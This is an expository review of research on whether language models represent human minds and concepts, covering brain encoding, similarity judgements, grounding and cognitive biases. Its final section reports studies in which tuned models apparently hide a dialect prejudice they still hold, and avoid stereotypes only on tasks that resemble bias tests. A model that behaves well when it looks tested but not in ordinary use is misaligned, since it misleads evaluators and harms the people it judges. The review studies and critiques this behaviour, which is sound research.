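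### Passing the story on

If the language network doesn't work out what Sally thinks, some other part of the brain has to get the relevant information from it. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, propose that deep understanding in general depends on this kind of transfer. On their account, the language network builds a shallow representation from knowledge of how people use words. It then exports information to other regions, which build models of minds, objects and places. The export might be selective, with information from stories about beliefs going to the theory-of-mind network and information from descriptions of rooms going elsewhere. Or the language network might send the same information to all of these regions, and each would process what is relevant to it.

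Casto and colleagues consider theory of mind the clearest case of the language network exporting information to other brain regions. The theory-of-mind network responds during the part of a passage that describes mental states, even when nobody asks the reader about them. Its activity is also partly synchronised with that of the language network during stories, which is indirect evidence that information passes between them. The evidence for most other regions is weaker, and the researchers acknowledge that some studies have found no sign of export. They also point out that a region may become active while a reader tries and fails to understand something.

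As part of their case that processing in the language network is shallow, they note that the network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about Sally walking her dog. But equally strong responses can have different patterns, so this doesn't show that the network represents the two sentences in the same way. The evidence from brain damage better supports the claim that detailed knowledge of the world lies outside the language network.

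According to Casto and colleagues, early language models such as GPT-2 are the clearest examples of systems that process language only shallowly. They don't extend this claim to all later models, and cite evidence that some models trained only on text develop separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking. Their proposal therefore leaves open whether current models represent minds, but it suggests that a better way to look for a resemblance is to measure how well a model's activations fit activity in the right temporoparietal junction.

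### What GPT-2 missed in Harry Potter

Most encoding studies report how well a model predicts brain responses, but Zhou and colleagues studied the prediction errors. They used MEG recordings from people who read chapters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* one word at a time, eight people for one chapter and four for another. They also recorded one person listening to six true stories from The Moth, a storytelling organisation. They predicted the response to each word with an encoding model based on GPT-2 XL, then ranked sentences by prediction error.

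They then gave GPT-3 samples of badly and well predicted sentences and had it suggest how the two groups differed. Another model checked the suggestions on further sentences. These are some of the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each set of stories:

| Stories | What the badly predicted sentences have more of | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | High emotional intensity | 0.010 |
| Harry Potter | Complex sentence structures or grammar | 0.015 |
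| Harry Potter | Conflicts between characters | 0.035 |
| The Moth | Fiction or exaggeration | 0.012 |
| The Moth | Emotional or dramatic language | 0.090 |
| The Moth | Emotional, personal narratives | 0.201 |

Zhou and colleagues identify two main gaps, in social and emotional understanding and in physical common sense. The first is well supported for Harry Potter, and ten people who compared pairs of sentences broadly agreed with the highest-ranked suggestions for that book. For The Moth, only the suggestion about fiction or exaggeration had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were really none. Complex grammar ranked as high as emotion in Harry Potter, although language models are supposed to handle it well. None of the top suggestions for either set of stories mentioned what characters believe or know.

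The encoding model also had a handicap unrelated to social understanding. For each word, GPT-2 XL received only the 19 words before it, while the people had the whole chapter in mind. Even if the model represents anger well, those 19 words often don't include the reason Harry is angry with Draco, which a reader would know. Emotional scenes probably depend more than most on earlier events, so some of the gap may reflect missing context. Rerunning the analysis with the full chapter as input would be an easy way to test this.

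The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on about 33,000 questions about people's feelings and social situations, such as how Sydney would feel after bursting into tears at work. The fine-tuned model fitted the Harry Potter recordings better than the original model did at most sensors between 50 and 300 milliseconds after each word. The improvement was larger for words that human raters had marked as social, particularly between 200 and 275 milliseconds. Better word prediction in general doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since the two models predicted other chapters of the book about equally well.

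This suggests that GPT-2's activations lacked something about social situations that affects how people process the words. But fine-tuning on practical questions, such as what to do with boiled butter, also improved the fit at almost every sensor in a similar period, so the advantage for social words is the more relevant evidence. That advantage appears in responses to single words a fraction of a second after they are shown, while a reader who learns that Draco has tricked Harry may need longer to work out what Harry now believes. The study also didn't isolate the theory-of-mind network.

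### Neurons that respond to other people's beliefs

A voxel contains many neurons, so a scan can't show what any one of them does. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded from single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Single Neurons Identified That Support Social Reasoning*, the participants were 11 people with motor disorders who were about to have electrodes implanted as treatment. They listened to short narratives and answered a question about each one aloud while the researchers recorded from 212 neurons.

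Some of these neurons responded differently to questions about another person's beliefs and to questions about physical facts. The researchers could also predict from the neurons' activity what the other person believed and whether the belief was true. The activity was related to how well participants answered. This evidence is much closer to the encoding claim about Sally than anything in the language network, because it concerns the content of a belief and who holds it. The evidence is still correlational, and Jamali and colleagues describe the cells as candidates that could support theory of mind. The sample was also small, with eleven patients and an average of 19 neurons each.

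In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) later looked for a parallel between these neurons and the units of language models. Finding a unit that responded differently to true and false beliefs would be interesting, but the result would need the same controls as a probe for Noor's beliefs.

Even a unit that passed these controls would share only one property with the neuron. The resemblance would be more convincing if the two also had similar weaknesses, for example if both distinguished true from false beliefs least clearly in the same stories. To check this, researchers would need to test both on the same set of stories.

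### How a model can score well for simple reasons

In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues argued that the field relied too heavily on brain scores. One of their concerns was how researchers split the data into a training set for the regression and a test set. In a widely used fMRI dataset, people read passages on 24 topics. A random split can put one sentence about beekeeping in the training set and the next sentence in the test set. The two sentences share a topic, and their recordings will be similar because fMRI responses change slowly, so the encoding model can score well by identifying which passage a sentence came from.

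When AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics out of the regression, the raw correlations for trained models fell by half. In the invented example above, that would reduce a correlation of 0.2 to 0.1, and a brain score of 0.5 to 0.25 if the ceiling stayed the same. Older results that depend on random division therefore need rechecking.

Networks with random weights still scored about half as well as trained ones under the stricter test. These networks have learned nothing, so their scores can't come from knowledge of language or minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues traced much of the effect to combining information from several words. Averaging the vectors for a sentence's words fitted the brain recordings better than a network that used only the last word. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture has something in common with the brain. A sceptic could reply that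 an average of random word vectors still records which words occurred, and that half the trained networks' score is high for so little information.

Whether models also capture how words fit together is a harder question. In one experiment, 30 people read 108 sentences in a scanner with a 7-tesla magnet, which gives more detailed images than the usual 3 tesla. The sentences came in six groups, each built from a small shared vocabulary, so that many pairs used nearly the same words but meant different things. Instead of fitting a regression, the researchers checked whether sentences with similar representations in a model also produced similar brain activity. For the 918 pairs with mostly shared words, the average correlations in the language network were:

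| How the sentence is represented | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Activations of transformers (average of six) | −0.045 |
| Diagram of how the parts of the sentence relate | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role, such as who acts | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that pairs a model treated as more alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers did better than word vectors that ignore word order, but worse than methods that explicitly record who does what to whom. Descriptions of beliefs depend on this kind of structure, since "Sally thinks Anne moved the marble" and "Anne thinks Sally moved the marble" contain the same words but describe different states of mind.

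Still, even the best correlation is tiny. The comparison also weights every dimension of a model's activations equally, while a regression can give more weight to the few that record who does what. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that this kind of similarity comparison was worse than regression at telling real text from random tokens. The result is a good reason to doubt that transformers represent sentences as a whole in the way the brain does, but their activations could still contain the relevant information.

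### Removing information to see what matters

A brain score alone can't show which of a model's many kinds of information produced the fit. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) describes studies, including work by Merlin and Toneva, that limit or change the linguistic information a model can use, then measure whether the model still predicts brain activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Oota and colleagues removed specific properties from already trained models. Removing information about syntax made the fit worse, so syntax must have contributed to it.

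This test is more demanding than a correlation, and it could apply to beliefs too. Researchers could record people reading stories like Noor's, remove the information about what she believes from a model's activations, and fit the regression again. If the model and the brain share this information, the fit to the right temporoparietal junction should get worse, while the fit to the language network should stay about the same. Removing information about what the café's screen shows would be a useful control, since it should have little effect on either fit.

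### Sparse features and a region for people

Lepori and colleagues give a different answer to the complaint that brain scores relate one black box to another. They used recordings from eight people who each listened to 200 sentences three times in a 7-tesla scanner. To predict the responses, they ran Gemma 2 2B, a small base model, and broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder, the method OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" feature. For each voxel, a regression then chose an average of 18 of the autoencoder's 32,000 features.

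The chosen features are easier to interpret than the full activations and predicted brain responses about as well. They also did better than a control the researchers credit to Hadidi and colleagues, which pairs brain responses with mismatched features. But the results also confirm some of the sceptics' suspicions. The researchers always included surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, averaged over the sentence. Adding the model's features to surprisal brought no significant improvement in the middle frontal gyrus, a frontal part of the language network, though it did improve predictions in temporal regions. Yet one of the two features selected most often across the language network mainly reflects how few tokens a sentence has. Since every sentence had the same number of words, this is a rough measure of how common the words are.

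The result closest to theory of mind came from voxels that responded reliably to the sentences, but whose responses were not well explained by how difficult a sentence was or how concrete its meaning was. Lepori and colleagues examined 160 of these voxels and found that 32 shared a profile of ten features, several of which concern people, relationships, emotions and pronouns. They then looked for the same profile in 1,490 other voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere.

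In five of the eight participants, a total of 178 voxels matched at least seven of the ten features, and 143 of those (80 percent) were in the area where earlier studies usually find the left temporoparietal junction's theory-of-mind region. Among 86 voxels that the features predicted well but in a different pattern, only 20 (23 percent) were in that area. This agreement is striking because the search did not use location. But neighbouring voxels in one person tend to behave alike, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to 178.

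Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the voxels belong to each participant's own theory-of-mind network, because they didn't run a false-belief task with these participants. Three participants didn't clearly show the pattern, and the study covered only the left hemisphere, where the location of this region varies more between people than on the right.

The features are also only distantly related to beliefs. One responds to descriptions of public figures, such as a chef who resigned or a singer who once ran for president. Another responds to informal talk about feelings and relationships, and may be responding to the informality as much as the feelings. A voxel whose activity tracks these features may respond to whether a sentence is about a person without responding to what that person thinks. Separate sentences also give a reader little chance to work out that somebody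 is mistaken. Working that out requires a story like Sally's, in which two people are equally present and only one of them has a false belief.

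## Comparing model concepts with human concepts

To understand Sally, people keep track of who saw what, but they also use concepts such as belief, surprise and hope. They know that suspecting something is more like believing it than like hoping for it. Psychologists study these similarities by asking people which concepts are alike, and a language model can answer the same questions. Most of this research is about objects and some covers emotions, but little deals with belief or knowledge.

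### Two ways to measure similarity

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third item can affect whether people pair the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if the third item is wine, because milk has more in common with wine.

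To find out what the choices depend on, researchers give each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative, and adjust the numbers until they predict the choices. The probability that someone picks object $k$ as the odd one out, and so pairs $i$ with $j$, is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the list for object $i$, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. With invented values on two dimensions, the lists might look like this:

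| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 to both, so people should pick the table as the odd one out 79 percent of the time. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs have 2, so people should pick the tomato 58 percent of the time. The procedure produces only numbers, and researchers name a dimension "food" after looking at the objects that score highest on it.

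The other common method, which researchers also used on the 108 scanned sentences, is representational similarity analysis. It correlates two tables of similarities, so one can come from people's ratings and the other from thousands of activations. Here are invented similarities for four emotions, with a crude system in the last column that knows only which emotions are pleasant:

| Pair | People | Language model | Crude system |
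|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, anxiety | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Joy, relief | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Anxiety, relief | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Fear, relief | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Anxiety, joy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fear, joy | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If we rank the pairs in each column, the language model's ranks have a correlation of 0.89 with people's. The crude system's ranks have a correlation of 0.83, although it can't tell fear from anxiety. A high correlation may therefore come from a single coarse distinction, so we should check how much agreement is left after accounting for it.

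### What models and people notice about objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, ran the odd-one-out task on 1,854 everyday objects. These can form 1.06 billion sets of three, and 12,340 people had already judged about 4.7 million of them from pictures. Du and colleagues gave the same trials to ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, which saw pictures. They then worked out 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number that earlier research had found in people.

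Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. Animals, food and technology were important for both models and for people. People also relied on dimensions such as "red", "black" and "tubular" that both models lacked, while ChatGPT had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks. The overlap is impressive for a system given only descriptions, but 0.4 is a generous standard for a match, because at that level one dimension accounts for just 16 percent of the variation in the other. The higher correlations in the paper, 0.71 for ChatGPT, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people, measure how well each group's dimensions reproduce its own choices, so they are not evidence of agreement between models and people.

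A model's choices are also an imperfect guide to its activations, so comparing its choices with people's gives only weak evidence about what it encodes. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues compared similarities from Llama 3.1's choices with similarities from its activations and found a correlation of 0.55. The two sets agreed with people's similarities about equally well, at 0.51 and 0.49.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compares 77 open models to find which kinds represent objects most like people do, using 35,000 similarity choices about 128 objects from each model. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of similarity to people, ahead of any measure of model size. Pre-training on images didn't help, and was associated with slightly worse agreement after adjusting for other differences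 between models, though few of the models had been trained on images.

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that post-training brings a model's representations closer to those of people, but post-training may just make the model better at the task. If a base model often fails to recognise that it should reply with one of two names, its choices are noisy and its concepts look less human than they are. Scores on an instruction-following test correlated at 0.68 with how closely models matched people, which fits this explanation. Comparing the activations of a base model and its tuned version on plain sentences about the same objects would help to decide between the two explanations, because neither model would have to follow instructions.

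### Do a model's concepts hold together?

If someone has a stable concept of a tomato, its similarities to other things should be roughly the same however one asks about them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared lists of features, choices among three items and ratings of pairs, and found that the similarities were consistent across tasks for people but not for models. A model's feature lists accounted for 89 percent of the variance in people's ratings of pairs, but its choices among three items accounted for only 69 percent, so how closely the model matched people depended partly on the task.

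GPT-4o's similarity ratings also depend on whether it is given words or pictures. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the model's ratings of object names correlated at only 0.48 to 0.53 with its ratings of pictures, while people's ratings of names correlated at 0.73 with similarities that came from pictures. This is a reason to doubt that the model uses one stable representation for both.

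*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) adds that models sort things into broad categories much as people do but are worse at capturing how typical each member is, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper treats concepts as a compromise between brevity and detail. Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children, which is shorter but keeps what matters. Models appear to compress more and to lose finer distinctions that people keep.

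The apparent contradiction with Du and colleagues, whose models used narrower categories than people did, may come from a difference in what was measured. *From Tokens to Thoughts* measured the arrangement of models' internal vectors, while Du and colleagues mainly measured choices, and the two can differ. Weak typicality could be a serious problem for mental states. A model that represents annoyance and rage only as kinds of anger doesn't capture a difference that affects what an angry person will do next.

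### Feelings, senses and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of words. It compared ratings of about 4,442 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all now several generations old, with two published sets of human ratings. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover seven dimensions, including valence (how good or bad something is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, cover how much someone experiences a thing through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. One of the senses is interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, such as a racing heart.

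Correlations with average human ratings were above 0.5 on most of the Glasgow dimensions, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 on valence. They were significantly lower for senses and actions. Xu and colleagues also compared how well a model agreed with one person with how well two people agreed with each other. The table gives some of the gaps in standard deviations. A positive number means that the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other:

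| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Interoception | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Vision | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Actions with the foot or leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |

Models could produce the negative numbers without understanding feelings better than people do, because they are trained on text by millions of people and may give something close to the common opinion. Suppose each person's ratings are a common opinion plus personal quirks, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.36. Someone who always gave the common opinion would have a correlation of 0.6 with each person, the square root of 0.36.

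GPT-4 came close to human agreement on most of the senses, which doesn't fit the paper's title very well. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions that people associate with vision, and the strength of this association accounted for 70 percent of the variation in its improvement. However, the gap for taste also almost disappeared, even though images don't convey taste. Gemini was also trained on images, yet did poorly on every sense in the table. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so better use of text could explain part of the gain.

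Text also contains more about the senses than one might expect. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT models rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. The ratings correlated with people's in all six datasets and reproduced known patterns such as the colour wheel. Xu and colleagues' result is therefore firmest for movement. In their comparison of similarity tables, the two GPT models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for actions.

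Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. This assumes that the models' ratings reflect their own concepts, which the prompts make doubtful. For arousal, the prompt asked how arousing "human beings think" each word is, so a model could do well by drawing on what people say about words. The published ratings may even have been in some models' training data. Xu and colleagues repeated part of the test with other sets of ratings and got similar results, but those sets are also public.

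### On which side do mental states fall?

Xu and colleagues found that text-only models rate how unpleasant or exciting a concept is about as people do, but do worst on interoception and action. Emotion concepts involve both kinds of quality. Fear, for example, is unpleasant and exciting, and it also involves a racing heart and an urge to run.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) suggests that newer models are still weak on the bodily side. It repeated with 21 models two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, and found that people and models differ greatly and consistently in how they ground abstract concepts in experience. The paper cites earlier evidence that people rely more on bodily sensations for emotions than for other abstract concepts. It also found features in the activations of Gemma models that relate to internal states. A model may thus encode that fear involves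 a racing heart but leave it out when asked what fear is like.

The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude's activations differ most in pleasantness and intensity, the two qualities on which Xu and colleagues' models did best. The crude system showed that pleasantness alone can produce most of the agreement between two tables of emotions. A harder test would check whether the model arranges equally unpleasant and equally intense emotions, such as rage and terror, as people do.

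None of the 18 dimensions in the two sets of norms is about whether a thought is true, so a model could match people on all of them without distinguishing "knows" from "thinks". The psychologists Diana Tamir, Mark Thornton and colleagues proposed that people arrange mental states by rationality (whether a state is more like thinking or feeling), social impact (how much it affects other people) and valence. Giving people and models sets of three states, such as "suspecting, knowing, hoping", would show whether models use the first two dimensions or rely only on valence.

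Even perfect agreement between models and people on the similarity of single words wouldn't test most of what Sally's story requires, because it wouldn't show whether a model can link an attitude to a person and a proposition. A thesaurus, for example, lists "suspect" near "believe" but contains no information about what Sally suspects.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Whole sentences come closer to propositions. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent whether an event could happen. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday makes no sense, which the researchers call inconceivable.

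The researchers averaged the differences in activations between matched sentences to get a direction from, say, improbable to impossible. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one's activations lay further along that direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked as well as or better than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. It also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words.

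People often disagree about what is possible. Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by its position along three of these directions, and fitted a regression that used the three numbers to predict how people's answers would divide. They always left out the sentence they were predicting. These are some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, with the share of people who should call the event possible:

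| Someone is about to... | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |

The regression was fitted to human answers, so some agreement was inevitable. But it had only three numbers per sentence, which limited how much it could memorise, and three random directions gave worse results. The activations seem to contain graded information about plausibility that the sentence's probability partly obscures, presumably because that probability also depends on factors such as how common the words are. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that pushing activations along the directions changes what models write.

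The model tracked through training learned to separate nonsense from everything else first, and improbable events from impossible ones last. Young children also have trouble with the last distinction. This similarity doesn't show that models and children learn in the same way, since fine distinctions are harder than coarse ones for almost any learner.

The same method could test whether models represent beliefs. "Sally looks in the box" describes an ordinary event if she watched Anne move the marble there, and an odd one if she didn't. If the model's representation of the event depends on what Sally knows, the sentence's position along the direction from probable to improbable should differ between the two cases. It should also shift towards probable if Sally missed the move but a friend phoned to tell her about it.

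### Predicting a choice without sharing the reason

Unlike the models in these comparisons, the model in *Centaur* (2024) was trained specifically to copy participants' choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on people's choices in many psychology experiments so that it could predict the choices of new participants. The training data include 2.6 million odd-one-out choices by 11,122 people, so Centaur's agreement with people on this task is not evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

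The main objection to using Centaur as a theory of the mind is that a model can predict a person's choice without reproducing the reasoning behind it. One participant in its data saw a boy, a burrito and a microscope, and rejected the burrito. She may have thought that the other two aren't food, or pictured a boy in a science lesson. A model could predict "burrito" on either basis, or on neither. The sample prompt also lists a participant's choices in order, with the key she pressed each time, so a model could improve its predictions by using any tendency she has to press one key.

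One could distinguish the two reasons for rejecting the burrito by replacing the microscope with a lamp. Someone who was sorting by food should still reject the burrito, while someone who was thinking of a science lesson would no longer have that link between the other two items. A model that predicts both choices correctly has at least captured something about the reason. Centaur would be more convincing as a theory if it kept passing such tests in experiments unlike those it trained on.

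The philosopher Chandra Sripada, speaking on the podcast Mindscape, agrees that counting similarities in behaviour won't settle whether models think as people do. But he considers models "cognitive cousins" of people because they reproduce odd effects whose causes psychologists partly understand, and he argues that such effects point to similar mechanisms. For example, people who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best, and models also give more weight to the first and last words of a list in their prompt.

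Matching an odd human effect is better evidence than matching an obvious answer, because fewer mechanisms would produce the odd effect. But in the list example, a person has to recall the middle of the list from memory, while a model still has every word in its input. If the model makes less use of the middle, the cause may be how its attention handles positions in a text. To show that the effect has a similar cause in models and people, researchers would have to find the mechanism in the model and show that interfering with it changes the effect in the way a theory of human memory predicts.

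### A shared world or shared opinions

If a model and a group of people arrange a set of concepts in nearly the same way, one explanation is that all the data describe the same world. This explanation, which researchers call the Platonic representation hypothesis, would weaken Levine's account for physical objects. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) attributes the similarity between networks to the relation between objects and their attributes. Lemons are yellow and sour whether one learns about them from photographs, from recipes or by tasting them, so any system that encodes those attributes will place lemons near limes.

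Some evidence supports this. *Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) asked people which of two pictures better fitted a caption, and found that their preferences matched the similarities between vision models and language models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) collects similar comparisons from research on children's concepts, brain recordings and smells.

The other explanation is that text contains human judgements. People write that envy is like jealousy, compile thesauruses and publish ratings of thousands of words. A model can learn these judgements whether or not they are right.

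A study of scene photographs suggests that exposure to the same world isn't enough to give models and people similar concepts. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared image networks with the same design, training pictures and random starting points. Some learned to name categories, and others learned to predict a language model's representations. The second kind matched people's similarity judgements better. Only the training target differed, so it must explain the result. Category labels may simply be a poor target, as the paper acknowledges, because they discard most of the information about how scenes relate to each other.

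Models and people could also agree because of how often people write about something. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. Larger models rated two years as more alike the further both were from about 2025, much as people make coarser distinctions between distant things. The researchers also found an uneven arrangement of years in three text-embedding models, and infer that this unevenness is already present in the training text. Embedding models are trained networks too, so this is indirect evidence. But recent years probably appear in far more varied contexts than the 1530s do, and a model could learn the pattern from that without anything like a human sense of time.

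For mental states, the two main explanations are hard to separate because most of what a text-only model can learn about feelings comes from what people write about them. The most useful cases are ones where people's shared opinion is mistaken. Researchers could message volunteers several times a day to ask how they feel, then measure how often anger gives way to guilt or to calm. They could then ask other people to estimate the same rates. If most people overestimate how often guilt follows anger, a model that has absorbed their opinions should too, while a model that has learned from traces of real feelings should come closer to the volunteers' records.

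The result would probably depend on the training text. A diary entry written an hour after a quarrel is imperfect evidence of how someone felt, while a novel reflects what its author thinks quarrels are like. Training one small model on diaries and another on fiction, then comparing both with the volunteers' records, would show how much the source matters.

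## Whether errors learned from text survive later training

A model trained on novels may learn that liars look away, even if real liars don't. But most people use only models that have also had post-training, which might remove such errors. Some researchers suspect that this later training changes how a model answers familiar questions but leaves most of what it learned from text in place. If so, a chatbot could pass the usual tests of how it treats people and still misjudge them in everyday use.

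### Copied mistakes and poor models of people

A model can be wrong about people because it copies mistakes that people make and write down. This would be expected if Levine is right that language models learn to copy what human minds do from what people write. The belief about liars and stereotypes would both be copied mistakes.

Alternatively, a model may form a poor picture of people that no author shares. For example, several open models predicted that characters in false-belief stories would look for an object in its old location even when the characters had watched someone move it. Post-training could teach such a model the right answers to familiar tests without improving its picture of people.

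Better text prediction should strengthen the mistakes a model copies from human text, because the model reproduces what people write more faithfully. It should also improve an inaccurate representation of people, because the inaccuracy leads to bad predictions. Copied mistakes should resemble human ones, but many of the reasoning errors that models make don't. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave models tasks that psychologists use to reveal cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical reasoning. Most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Even GPT-3.5, which made human-like mistakes most often, made them in only 21.7 percent of its responses.

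An error learned from text might survive a reworded question, further fine-tuning, an increase in the model's size, or training to reason. Surviving one of these doesn't mean it would survive the others.

### Asking without naming the group

Racial stereotypes are the best-documented case of an error that survives rewording. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method that sociolinguists use with recordings of different accents. They gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", in African American English, and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The models then had to say what kind of person would write each tweet. For an adjective $t$, such as "lazy", the association score is

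$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid a_i)}{p(t \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is a tweet in African American English and $s_i$ is its counterpart in standardised American English. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after one tweet and 1 percent after the other, that pair contributes 0.69. A positive average links the adjective to African American English.

GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompt named African Americans, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when the only clue to race was dialect. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of the others.

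To see what human feedback does, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned on human ratings. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the racial group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change was statistically significant in the top row but not in the bottom row. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback taught the model to conceal a prejudice it still had. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) likens the model to people who reject prejudice when asked but still show biased associations.

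"Conceal" may be too strong a word because it suggests that one prejudice produced both rows. The model could instead have learned one association with the words "African American" and another with the dialect. In that case, raters who saw answers about African Americans would have corrected only the association with the words. The comparison also uses only 18 measurements, which may be too few to detect a moderate change in the bottom row.

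Newer models show similar biases. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models again rated African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when they were given both versions of a tweet side by side, as they might be when ranking job applicants.

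The gap also grew when the prompt named the dialect. This need not contradict the earlier finding that models are more careful when a group is named, because the prompts differed. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and included no dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled tweets that were still in dialect. A model could respond well to the first kind of prompt and badly to the second.

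*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini avoided stereotypes on tasks that resembled bias tests but produced them on tasks that didn't. Grok 4.1 was heavily biased on every task, which the paper attributes to weaker safety training. That is plausible, but models from different companies also differ in many other ways.

Translating the question changes the wording more drastically. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. Signs of the availability heuristic, judging things to be common because examples come to mind easily, appeared consistently but not uniformly. Confirmation bias, looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks, appeared only when ChatGPT worked in Russian. In every other condition the models did better than the human control group, so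 not all well-known human biases persist.

A bias in a tuned model may also come from the tuning. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, often give lower scores to text in African American English. Post-training could also be why DeepSeek R1 refuses to agree that users hold the false beliefs they report.

### Swapping the tuning data

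Two tuned models usually differ in both their pre-training and their tuning data, so comparing their biases can't show which is responsible. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping tuning data between models. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections, Tulu-2 and Flan, repeating each combination with three random seeds. OLMo tuned on Flan should resemble T5 tuned on Flan if tuning data determined the biases, or OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 if the base model mattered more.

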